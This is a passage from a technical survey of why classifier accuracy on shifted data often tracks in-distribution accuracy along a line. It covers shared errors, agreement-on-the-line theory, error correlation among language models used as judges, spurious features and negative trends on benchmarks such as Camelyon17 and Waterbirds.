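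The argument doesn't explain why models should be near the lower limit rather than in the middle of the permitted band. Mania and Sra also chose the δ values to fit tightly around the same models' answers, so it is less surprising that some models come close to the limit.

### Models above the line

If shared errors keep models on the line, models off the line should have unusually high dominance probabilities, unless adding them to the collection makes the two distributions no longer close. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with two models that lie above the ImageNetV2 line. One was a large ResNet that Google had pretrained on about 300 million of its own images, tested partway through fine-tuning on ImageNet. The other was CLIP, without any ImageNet training.

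The pretrained ResNet and CLIP both had higher dominance probabilities on ImageNet than any pair of ordinary models, but the closeness condition still held. Every ordinary model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet images. The pretrained ResNet classified 10% of these correctly, or 237 images, and CLIP about 8%. The 237 images belonged to 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern among them. After they finished training the ResNet on ImageNet, it was back on the line and its dominance probabilities had fallen to ordinary levels.

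These results fit the explanation well, but a model can make unshared errors and still lie close to the line. CLIP lay almost on the line after ImageNet training, yet its dominance probabilities were still higher than those of ordinary models. This is consistent with the theorem, whose conditions are sufficient for a line but not necessary. Likewise, in the Gaussian class model, linear classifiers trained on separate examples make almost independent errors and still fall on a line.

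### A condition that can only be checked afterwards

To measure closeness, researchers need to know which examples each model gets right on labelled shifted data. With that information they can already draw the scatter plot, so they can't use the condition to predict whether a new shift will produce a line.

On Camelyon17, for example, some pairs of models with 95% in-distribution accuracy differ by 45 points on the new hospital's slides. The better model must be right and the other wrong on at least 45% of those slides. In-distribution, that can happen on at most 5% of slides, because each model is wrong on only 5%. The shift has made these cases at least nine times as common, so the distributions are far from close. This correctly classifies Camelyon17 as a shift where a linear relationship isn't guaranteed, but only by restating that the models' accuracies differ widely on the new slides.

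Closeness also depends on which models are in the collection. Mania and Sra left out one of Recht and colleagues' 67 ImageNet models, a method from before the neural-network era. Including it would add 12,870 outcomes, of which 666 violate the measured closeness values, some by a wide margin. They couldn't explain why this model's outcomes change so much, and two very similar models did not cause such violations. The omitted model still lies near the line, like the others. The proof allows some violations, because a model is close to the line if the condition holds for it together with the two end models.

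### Error overlap among current language models

Mania and Sra leave open whether models make similar errors because of the training data, the kind of model or something else. Researchers have since measured error similarity in language models many more times, mostly to find out whether one model can catch another's mistakes. They use different measures, not all of which are relevant to the linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.

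In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) start from error consistency, defined as

(observed similarity − similarity expected by chance) / (1 − similarity expected by chance)

The 2019 ImageNet averages of 0.85 and 0.62 give a value of about 0.6. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the mistakes of the more accurate models were more alike.

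*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture, with the other recorded characteristics held equal. More accurate models agreed more even when they came from different companies and had different base architectures.

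Both studies suggest that the cause of similar errors isn't confined to one developer or design. But the theorem depends only on which questions a model gets right, not on which wrong answer it gives. Two models that miss the same questions with different wrong answers satisfy its ordering condition perfectly, although they would score low on CAPA and on Kim, Garg and colleagues' measure.

Correlation between errors is closer to what the theorem requires. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average pairwise correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a larger collection of 67 models, all were wrong on 5.2% of mathematics problems from MATH-500, whereas a Gaussian model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is based on only 17 problems,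 but it suggests that some problems are too hard for all of the models. Such problems raise the correlation between errors without bringing the models closer to a line, because outcomes in which all the models fail do not affect the bound.

How much overlap in errors counts as unusual depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether AI models agree too much depends on how researchers define "independence" and which models and questions they include. Much of the excess overlap among ImageNet networks disappears when the baseline is the Gaussian difficulty model instead of independent errors, so shared errors and shared difficulty can be two descriptions of the same pattern. Dominance probability doesn't require a baseline, but it is small whenever the better model is very accurate.

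A low dominance probability is compatible with almost unrelated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), measured how strongly language models' errors were correlated when they judged which of two responses was better. On RewardBench, a set of such pairs with known answers, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. Between leading models and small models with downloadable weights, the correlation was only 0.07. Yet at the two groups' average accuracies of 89% and 66%, a correlation of 0.07 implies a dominance probability of about 0.06, which is within the range that Mania and Sra found for ImageNet. The small judge would still be right on more than half of the pairs that the leading one got wrong.

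Hossain and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors that leading models share, but did not identify it. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. Each pair's difficulty, as measured by the small models, did not explain the shared errors, since adjusting for it left the average correlation between leading models on RewardBench almost unchanged, at 0.47. Training small judges with reinforcement learning slightly lowered the correlation between their errors.

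## Why agreement between classifiers can follow the same line

Researners need labels to check whether classifiers share errors on shifted data. But they can measure agreement, the share of examples on which two classifiers give the same prediction, without labels. In 2022, Baek and colleagues found that agreement also follows a line, often nearly the same line as accuracy.

### The agreement line

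They plotted each pair of networks as a point, with in-distribution agreement on the horizontal axis and agreement on shifted data on the vertical axis, both on probit scales. The table lists the fitted lines next to the accuracy lines given earlier for the same networks.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
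| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photos (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
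| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

On the fitted lines for CIFAR-10.1, a network with 90% accuracy on the original images scores about 80.6% on the new ones, and two networks that agree on 90% of the original images agree on about 81.4% of the new ones. In the last two rows, neither the accuracies nor the agreements form a clear line. Among the rows with clear lines, only CIFAR-10.2 had a difference in slope that was statistically distinguishable from zero when Baek and colleagues refitted both lines to 1,000 random subsets of ten networks.

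The pattern held for pairs of networks with different architectures and for pairs of snapshots from a single training run, but not for other types of classifier. On CIFAR-10 with fog, random forests, kernel machines and linear models had accuracies on the same line as the networks, but the agreement between two such classifiers of the same type followed a line with a different slope and intercept.

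### Why this constrains a theory

The accuracies of two classifiers only loosely constrain how often they agree. In a two-class task, two classifiers with 90% accuracy could agree on anything from 80% to 100% of examples. To reproduce the agreement line, a theory must therefore also predict how much more often classifiers disagree after the shift.

The Gaussian difficulty model shows that a theory can explain the accuracy line without explaining why agreement follows the same line. In the earlier worked example (σ = 1, and a uniform rise in difficulty of 0.57), the accuracies lie exactly on a probit line. Suppose the task has two classes and the classifiers answer independently once difficulty is fixed. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy then agree on 77.4% of the original examples and 70.0% of the shifted ones, but the accuracy line maps 77.4% to 63.7%. The perfect ordering of classifiers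 in the shared-error theorem fits even less well, because two classifiers that matched each other's accuracy on both distributions would never disagree on a two-class task.

An earlier finding about in-distribution data is also not enough to explain why agreement follows the same line as accuracy. On such data, two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds agree about as often as each is right. If that held on shifted data too, the agreement and accuracy lines would coincide. But Baek and colleagues' pairs include different architectures and snapshots, for which agreement does not equal average accuracy.

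### Agreement and the angle between weight vectors

The 2025 theory by Baek and colleagues also uses linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with a shift that only rescales the class centres and the covariance. The accuracies then lie exactly on the line through chance derived earlier, with slope m = α/γ.

Suppose the clouds are round and two classifiers have weight vectors w₁ and w₂. Each classifier is right when the product of its weighted sum and the label is positive. Each product, divided by its standard deviation, is a normal variable whose mean is the probit of that classifier's accuracy. The correlation ρ between the two variables is the cosine of the angle between w₁ and w₂. The classifiers agree when the two products have the same sign. The shift multiplies both means by m but leaves ρ unchanged.

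If the vectors are perpendicular, ρ is zero and the errors are independent. With m = 0.7, two classifiers with 90% in-distribution accuracy have 81.5% shifted accuracy. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82.0% of in-distribution examples and 0.815² + 0.185² = 69.9% of shifted ones. The accuracy line would turn 82.0% into 73.9%. Other angles require the bivariate normal distribution:

| Angle between weight vectors | In-distribution agreement | Shifted agreement | Accuracy line's value |
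|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 92.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| 60° | 86.5% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| 64° | 85.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 90° | 82.0% | 69.9% | 73.9% |

The accuracies are the same in every row, but the pair's agreement lies on the accuracy line only when the angle between the weight vectors is about 64 degrees. Even a perfect accuracy line therefore doesn't guarantee that agreement has the same slope. For the slopes to match, something about training has to put the weight vectors at roughly that angle.

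### The role of random starting weights

Baek and colleagues' candidate is gradient descent from random starting weights. They write the mixtures introduced earlier, which stand in for partly trained classifiers, as

w = a · w\* + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

where w\* is the best possible classifier, scaled to length 1, and ε is a random unit vector perpendicular to it, drawn afresh for each classifier. At the start of training a is 0, and it would reach 1 at the end. For round clouds, a is also the probit of the classifier's accuracy divided by the probit of the best possible accuracy.

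The cosine of the angle between two such classifiers is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ · (ε₁ᵀε₂). The last term is small because random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. With 500 dimensions, its absolute value is below 0.13 with 95% probability, whatever the values of b₁ and b₂. The two accuracies and the best possible accuracy therefore almost determine the angle. For the 90% classifiers in the table, the angle is 64 degrees if the best possible accuracy is about 97.4%.

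Baek and colleagues prove only the formula for the average cosine and the bound on its variation, both for round clouds. They used a numerical search to find the range of cosines that puts agreement within 0.05 probits of the accuracy line, then fitted a polynomial to that range by hand. Real gradient descent doesn't follow a straight path from ε to w\*, although logistic regressions trained in simulation had nearly the same spread of cosines as the idealised classifiers.

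The analysis yields three conditions for a matching agreement line:

- **The task must be learnable to high accuracy.** Otherwise, good classifiers lie close to w\* and therefore to each other, and they agree too often after the shift. The fitted polynomial puts the ideal best accuracy at 98.2% for a slope of 0.9 and 99.7% for a slope of 0.4.
- **The shift must not be too large.** The acceptable range of cosines narrows as m falls. At m = 0.2, the idealised classifiers no longer followed the accuracy line.
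- **The variance must be spread over many directions.** If it isn't, the random parts of two classifiers can overlap substantially by chance. In one simulation, three of 500 directions held 83% of the variance. The accuracies still lay exactly on a line, but the agreements scattered.

Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features of CIFAR-10 images behave much as the last two conditions suggest. Agreement fitted a line clearly worse than accuracy did on six of 19 corruptions, including Gaussian noise (R² of 0.78 for agreement and 0.93 for accuracy) and glass blur (0.85 and 0.92). For fog, both values were 0.99. For those six corruptions, the variance of the features was concentrated in fewer directions. The weakest agreement fits came from the largest shifts. However, the corruptions probably also changed the shape of the covariance, which the analysis of rescaling shifts does not cover.

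For shifts that scatter the accuracies, Baek and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. If the worst classifier falls below the accuracy line by some distance in probits, some pair's agreement must move by at least a fixed share of that distance. The proof compares the worst classifier with w\*, because agreement with an almost perfect classifier is almost the same as accuracy. With m = 0.7, a best accuracy of 97.4% and a worst accuracy of 60%, the share is 82%. They conclude that the accuracies can't be scattered if agreement follows a clean line. But the bound covers only one of three terms in a pair's distance from the agreement line, and the other two, from the angle and from any change in the covariance, could offset it.

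### Disagreement in random-feature regression

An earlier theory had reached a less favourable result. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied the random-feature networks that Tripuraneni and colleagues had used to derive a line for squared error. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two networks' predictions, and distinguished pairs by what the two networks have in common:

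- independent pairs have different random first layers and different training examples
- shared-sample pairs have different first layers but the same training examples
- shared-weight pairs have the same first layer but different training examples

For overparameterised networks without a ridge penalty, independent and shared-sample disagreement each follow an exact line as the width varies, with the same slope as the error line, though the intercepts can differ.

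A network's expected error has one part that comes from the random first layer, one that comes from the choice of training examples, and one that remains when predictions are averaged over both. Above the interpolation threshold, only the first-layer part depends on the width, through the factor n/(p − n) from the error formula. Shared-sample disagreement is twice the first-layer part. Independent disagreement is twice the sum of the first-layer and training-example parts, so it excludes the part that remains after averaging. The slope of the line is therefore determined by the first-layer part, and the intercept by the parts that don't change with width.

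In the two-level hard shift used earlier, with two training examples per input dimension, Lee and colleagues' formulas give:

| Quantity | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.14 | 0.034 |
| Independent disagreement | 1.14 | 0.006 |
| Shared-sample disagreement | 1.14 | 0 |

Estimating the error line from shared-sample disagreement gives the right slope but underestimates every shifted error by 0.034. This is a large mistake for very wide networks, whose shifted error is only 0.121.

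Shared-weight disagreement does not follow a line because it lacks the variation that comes from the first layer alone. That variation shrinks with width at a different rate from n/(p − n), so no single slope relates disagreement on the two distributions. Below the interpolation threshold, none of the three kinds of disagreement follows a line. With a ridge penalty, independent and shared-sample disagreement follow their lines only approximately.

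Lee and colleagues also trained random-feature networks on real images, using 1,000 examples and between 3,000 and 49,000 features. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17, but error showed no clear line on the last two. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the rule linking inputs to labels, which affects error but not disagreement. Baek and colleagues' deep networks didn't produce a clear line for disagreement without one for error, but these random-feature networks did, so an agreement line can't guarantee an accuracy line for every family of models.

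### Why the two theories differ

Results on intercepts conflict largely because they use different measures. In a balanced two-class task, independent random guessers are right half the time and agree half the time. On probit axes, the accuracy and agreement lines in the Gaussian theory therefore both pass through the origin, so they coincide if their slopes match. Squared error has no such common point. As random-feature networks trained on the same examples become wider, their disagreement falls to zero but their error does not.

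The two theories also vary different properties of the classifiers. Baek and colleagues follow classifiers from random weights towards the best one, which changes their accuracy and their angle together. Lee and colleagues vary only the width, which leaves the average prediction fixed. Lee and colleagues allow any change of input covariance, whereas Baek and colleagues' matching result requires a rescaling. Neither theory covers deep networks that learn different features, for which the matching intercepts were first observed. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), work on the agreement line also hadn't given conditions under which independently trained models agree.

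### Where the differences between models come from

The Gaussian theory relies on each classifier having its own random starting point. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested how much this matters for large pretrained models, which developers often adapt to a task with only brief further training. They made collections of models from one pretrained model by varying one thing at a time: the final layer's random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data they trained on.

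With CLIP, agreement followed a line in all three collections, but that line matched the one for accuracy only when the collection used random final layers. Changing the data order or the subset made the agreement line steeper and close to the diagonal, so the models kept agreeing on shifted data even as their accuracy fell. The language models GPT-2 and OPT showed the same effect, but more weakly. The table gives the average percentage error when Saxena and colleagues used agreement to estimate shifted performance.

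| What differed between models | CIFAR-10 corruptions (CLIP) | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence-pair classification (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for this, but the Gaussian theory suggests a reason. Classifiers with the same starting weights have the same ε, so the angle between them is small. With m = 0.7 and a best accuracy of 97.4%, two such classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 90% would agree on 89.7% of in-distribution examples and 89.6% of shifted ones, almost exactly on the diagonal. If their agreement followed the accuracy line, they would agree on 81.2% of shifted examples.

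The same calculation wrongly predicts that snapshots from one run of training from scratch should also lie near the diagonal, because they share their starting weights. In the 2022 experiments, they followed the accuracy line. Saxena and colleagues likewise found that after long training from scratch, any one of the three sources of variation was enough for agreement to follow that line. Presumably, the randomness of a long run separates the networks in ways that the straight path from ε to w\* leaves out.

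Their CLIP results show that linear classifiers can also have matching lines when they use CLIP's features, although those on raw CIFAR-10 pixels did not. The models can also differ in their pretraining. Language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, fine-tuned on the same task, shared one line for both accuracy and agreement. Without fine-tuning, agreement didn't reliably predict the performance of different pretrained models.

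### Tests on shifts without a line

If the accuracy and agreement lines depend on related conditions, a change that restores one should often restore the other. Kim and colleagues observed this when they adapted networks to unlabelled shifted images. On Camelyon17, the R² for agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.97, and the R² for accuracy also ended at 0.97. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the error of accuracy estimates based on agreement fell from 12.0% to 2.3%. The two lines had matching slopes and intercepts across the shifts they tested, although their theoretical analysis covers only the accuracy line.

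Without adaptation, agreement can be a very poor guide to accuracy on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* used agreement to rank models by their expected shifted accuracy, then measured the rank correlation with the true ranking (1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10, but −0.64 on Camelyon17, −0.53 on a group of chest X-rays and 0.16 on a group of face photographs. In the X-ray and face datasets, the test group was one for which relying on a spurious correlation, such as that between blond hair and being female, leads to the wrong answer. Models that rely on the same spurious correlation can make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong. Too little variety among the models probably doesn't fully explain these two failures, because models trained by the same recipe gave a correlation of 0.91 on PACS, a collection of photographs,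 paintings, cartoons and sketches.

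## Spurious features and negative correlation between the two accuracies

In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a classifier may take any animal on grass for a cow. A spurious feature like this background can cause classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy to do worse after the shift. This can happen even in a model with only two features.

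### One core feature and one spurious feature

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is normal with mean y and variance 1 on both distributions. The spurious feature has the same mean and variance in-distribution, but its mean is −y after the shift. The noise terms in the two features are independent.

A linear classifier gives weight cos t to the core feature and sin t to the spurious one. The squared weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the features has standard deviation 1. The product of this sum and the label has mean cos t + sin t in-distribution and cos t − sin t on shifted data. As in the Gaussian class model, these means are the probits of the two accuracies.

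| Angle t | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (core feature only) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 15° | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| 30° | 91.4% | 64.3% |
| 45° (equal weights) | 92.1% | 50.0% |

The two features are equally informative in-distribution, so the best in-distribution classifier weights them equally, but it does no better than guessing after the shift. As the angle increases from 0° to 45°, in-distribution accuracy rises and shifted accuracy falls. On probit axes, the points lie on an arc of a circle because the squares of the two probits add up to 2.

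The covariance stays the same in this example, so a change in its shape can't be the cause. The shift in the Gaussian class theorem has a random direction, whereas here it runs along a feature that improves classifiers' accuracy on the training data.

### Adding an uninformative feature

Now add a third feature with mean 0 and variance 1 for both classes. It says nothing about the label, but a classifier trained on few examples will give it some weight by accident. Let the three weights be r cos t, r sin t and √(1 − r²), so that a smaller r means more wasted weight. The two probits become

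- in-distribution: r · (cos t + sin t)
- shifted: r · (cos t − sin t)

Classifiers with the same t but different r therefore lie on a straight line through the origin, with slope (cos t − sin t)/(cos t + sin t). The slope is 1 at t = 0°, 0.58 at 15°, 0.27 at 30° and zero at 45°. At t = 15°, reducing r from 1 to 0.5 lowers in-distribution accuracy from 89.0% to 73.0% and shifted accuracy from 76.0% to 63.8%.

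The same features and shift can thus give a rising line or a falling arc, depending on the classifiers tested. On the probit plot, r determines a classifier's distance from the origin and t determines its direction. Classifiers that differ mainly in r, perhaps because they were trained on different amounts of data, will form a rising line. Those that differ mainly in t will form a falling arc, and those that vary independently in both will scatter.

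### Conditions for the sign of the trend

Most real shifts probably weaken a spurious feature without reversing it completely. Let its mean on shifted data be k · y, where k = 1 means no change and k = −1 a full reversal, and let w be a classifier's weight on it. For weights of total length 1,

shifted probit = in-distribution probit − (1 − k) · w

Suppose w rises by an average of b for each unit of in-distribution probit across the tested classifiers. The fitted trend then has slope 1 − (1 − k) · b, which is negative if b exceeds 1/(1 − k). This threshold is 0.5 if the feature fully reverses, 1 if it becomes useless and 2 if it keeps half its strength. Differences in w among classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy scatter the points around the trend.

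The next table shows how the classifier with equal weights performs as k falls. A classifier that uses only the core feature scores 84.1% in every row.

| Spurious mean k after the shift | Shifted accuracy with equal weights | Slope if classifiers differ only in wasted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 76.0% | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 63.8% | 0.25 |
| −1 | 50.0% | 0 |

With k = 0.5, the spurious feature still helps. It hurts the equal-weight classifier overall only if k is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41).

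*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and concludes that the linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. Since most leading benchmarks still show the trend, the paper argues that they don't contain the harmful shifts they were meant to test for. This would also explain why ordinary training often achieves higher shifted accuracy on these benchmarks than methods designed to avoid spurious features. For future benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features go with which labels.

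In the two-feature model with k = 0, relying on the spurious feature lowers shifted accuracy by eight points. Yet classifiers that all weight the two features equally and differ only in wasted weight still fall exactly on a rising line. The trend must disappear if the collection includes every possible classifier, but the classifiers that researchers train may all rely on the spurious feature to a similar degree. A linear trend on a benchmark is therefore not good evidence that its spurious features are harmless unless the tested models differ in how much they use them.

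A spurious feature can hurt performance on shifted data even if its means don't change. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues prove a result for linear regression when the shift changes only the noise in the spurious features. Adding another spurious feature lowers the in-distribution squared error, but raises the shifted error if the feature's noise changes by more than a threshold. Similarly, in the two-feature classifier, if the spurious feature keeps its means but its variance rises from 1 to more than 3, weighting the two features equally gives lower shifted accuracy than using the core feature alone.

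In all these examples, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, so using it improves in-distribution predictions. Bombari and Mondelli show that ridge regression can rely on a spurious feature even when it adds no such information. In their setup, the label depends only on the core feature (such as a boat), and the spurious feature (the blue water behind it) is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance, they replace the core part of each input with an unrelated one and compute the covariance between the regression's output and the original label.

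With no penalty and enough training data, this reliance is zero on average. But around the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution error, reliance is positive and grows with the penalty. A slightly smaller penalty would therefore raise in-distribution error a little and reduce the model's reliance on the water. If the outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, a reliance of 0.6 implies a squared error of at least 0.4 on data where boats and backgrounds occur independently. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The 0.4 is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the total shifted error rises whenever reliance does.

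### Curved relations between subpopulations

Liang and colleagues found a curved relation between accuracy on majority and minority groups, and it was strongest in the three of their six datasets that had a spurious feature. In one of these, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs were outdoors. In another, the task was to classify images as showing something that travels by air or by land. Aeroplanes made up 90% of the air images and horses made up 90% of the land images, so an image of a vehicle nearly always belonged to the air class.

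On probit axes, the curve became a straight line for datasets without a spurious feature, as in earlier studies, but stayed curved for datasets with one. Liang and colleagues then varied the strength of the spurious correlation in the air-and-land task while keeping 10,000 training images, with 5,000 per class and 6,000 vehicles to 4,000 animals. Only the distribution of vehicles and animals between the air and land classes changed, and the curve bent more as that distribution became more lopsided. This experiment is better evidence that the spurious correlation causes the curvature than the comparison between datasets is, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

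The curve also appeared with three equally large groups of photographs, cartoons and sketches, and with three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift. It therefore doesn't depend on unequal group sizes or on ordinary training.

A simulation by Liang and colleagues helps to explain the shape. The spurious feature matches the label in its majority group and conflicts with the label in its minority group. In the two-feature model, accuracy on the majority group is the in-distribution accuracy derived above, and accuracy on the minority group is the shifted accuracy after a full reversal. Suppose that classifiers learn the spurious feature first, because it is easier, and the core feature later. The weights below are invented, and any remaining weight is on the uninformative feature. The last column is for a test set with equal numbers of examples from both groups.

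| Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 72.6% | 34.5% | 53.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 84.1% | 42.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 91.1% | 56.0% | 73.6% |

Minority accuracy falls while classifiers learn the spurious feature and rises once they learn the core one. The probits of the majority accuracies are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.35, and those of the minority accuracies are 0, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.15, so the probit transform can't straighten the curve. If classifiers learned all useful features in fixed proportion, the points would lie on a line. Liang and colleagues likewise report that, in datasets with a spurious feature, the two accuracies are negatively correlated over one range of models and positively correlated over another, with a turning point between them.

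In the simulation, the core features were ten times as noisy as the spurious ones. Logistic regressions with different settings produced the curve, which bent more when the data had more spurious features or a larger majority. Once the simulated classifiers had converged, both accuracies were close to 100% and the curve shrank to a corner of the plot, whereas on real images it persisted at every stage of training.

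Their theorem offers another explanation, in which the accuracy gap between the groups is proportional to the product of two differences. The first is the difference between the classes in the share of examples from the majority group, which measures the spurious correlation. The second is the difference between the classifier's accuracies on the two classes. In the air-and-land experiment, if vehicles make up 90% of one class and 30% of the other, a classifier that scores 95% on the first class and 85% on the second has a gap of about six points. Moving a classifier's decision threshold trades accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other along a curve, so classifiers that differ mainly in their threshold would also have a curved relation between their accuracies on the two groups.

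This argument leaves out the spurious feature. The proof assumes that, among examples with the same label, the inputs don't depend on the group, so indoor cats must look like outdoor cats. The gap then comes only from differences in the groups' class mix. Liang and colleagues describe the threshold argument as simplified, and different networks may not behave like one network with different thresholds.

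Spurious features also separate the agreement curve from the accuracy curve. The two curves nearly coincided on the three datasets without a spurious feature. On the other three, the agreement curve was higher, probably because the models made the same mistakes, so estimating accuracy from agreement would give too high a value.

### Negative trends in real data

The theory shows that a negative trend is possible, but not that one occurs in the data researchers use. Teney and colleagues consider it more important to know whether one occurs in practice. They cite a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any of its datasets.

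The makers of Camelyon17 had trained ten networks on tissue slides, varying only the random seed. For their main experiment, Teney and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and retrained its last layer with ten new seeds, saving the result after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained 24,000 more classifiers on the same features in groups of 24, with an extra penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features.

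Among ordinary classifiers built on the same network, longer training tended to raise in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy on slides from an unseen hospital. The effect was small, and on one of the two unseen hospitals both accuracies varied by only two or three points within a network. The classifiers trained for diversity covered a much wider range. Their shifted accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell. This made the negative trend much easier to see, although it was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others.

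The choice of models could hide this pattern completely. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the classifiers trained for ten passes, they got a vertical band, as Wenzel and colleagues had. Overall accuracy on the new hospital's data differed so much between networks that the smaller trade-off within each one was no longer visible. Teney and colleagues argue that testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, because different architectures often learn similar features.

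They found negative trends on four of five further datasets, without using the diversity penalty:

- **Research abstracts from later years, in 172 categories.** There was a clear trade-off between the two accuracies, both within training runs and between training methods.
- **Waterbirds**, in which the usual pairing of bird and background reverses in the test data. The trend was negative both for fully trained networks and for linear classifiers on fixed features.
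- **Online comments labelled as toxic or not.** The trade-off was pronounced when they trained the whole network, but minimal when they trained only a linear classifier.
- **Yearbook portraits from later years.** The trend was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

On the fifth, a set of hospital records, the two measures mostly rose together.

These results vary in strength. For Waterbirds and the online comments, "shifted accuracy" means accuracy on the group where a model does worst, which consists of examples where a spurious feature misleads. Average accuracy might show a different pattern, as it does in the equal-mix column of the worked example. Most of the negative trends also appear between stages of training or between training methods, while Miller and colleagues mainly compared models across architectures and settings. Both sets of findings can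 therefore be correct. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common negative trends are, but conclude that developers shouldn't choose a model by in-distribution accuracy alone.

They also propose an informal ordering by the size of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones a vertical band or no clear trend, still larger ones a negative trend, and extreme ones a flat line at low accuracy. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a shift that halves the class means of both features in the two-feature model is large, yet it puts every classifier on a rising line of slope 0.5. The trend depends on whether the shift affects some of the features that classifiers use differently from others.

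According to Teney and colleagues, more data of the same kind would not remove the problem either, because a larger sample from a biased training distribution would have the same bias.

### Subsets hidden by an overall average

To find subsets of shifted data with a negative correlation, Salaudeen and colleagues built a method called OODSelect.

1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly.
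2. For a chosen subset size, they gave every example a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belonged to the subset.
3. They adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to make the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
4. They then measured the correlation on other models that had played no part in the selection.

The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

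| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from a different photograph collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photos from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
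| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images.

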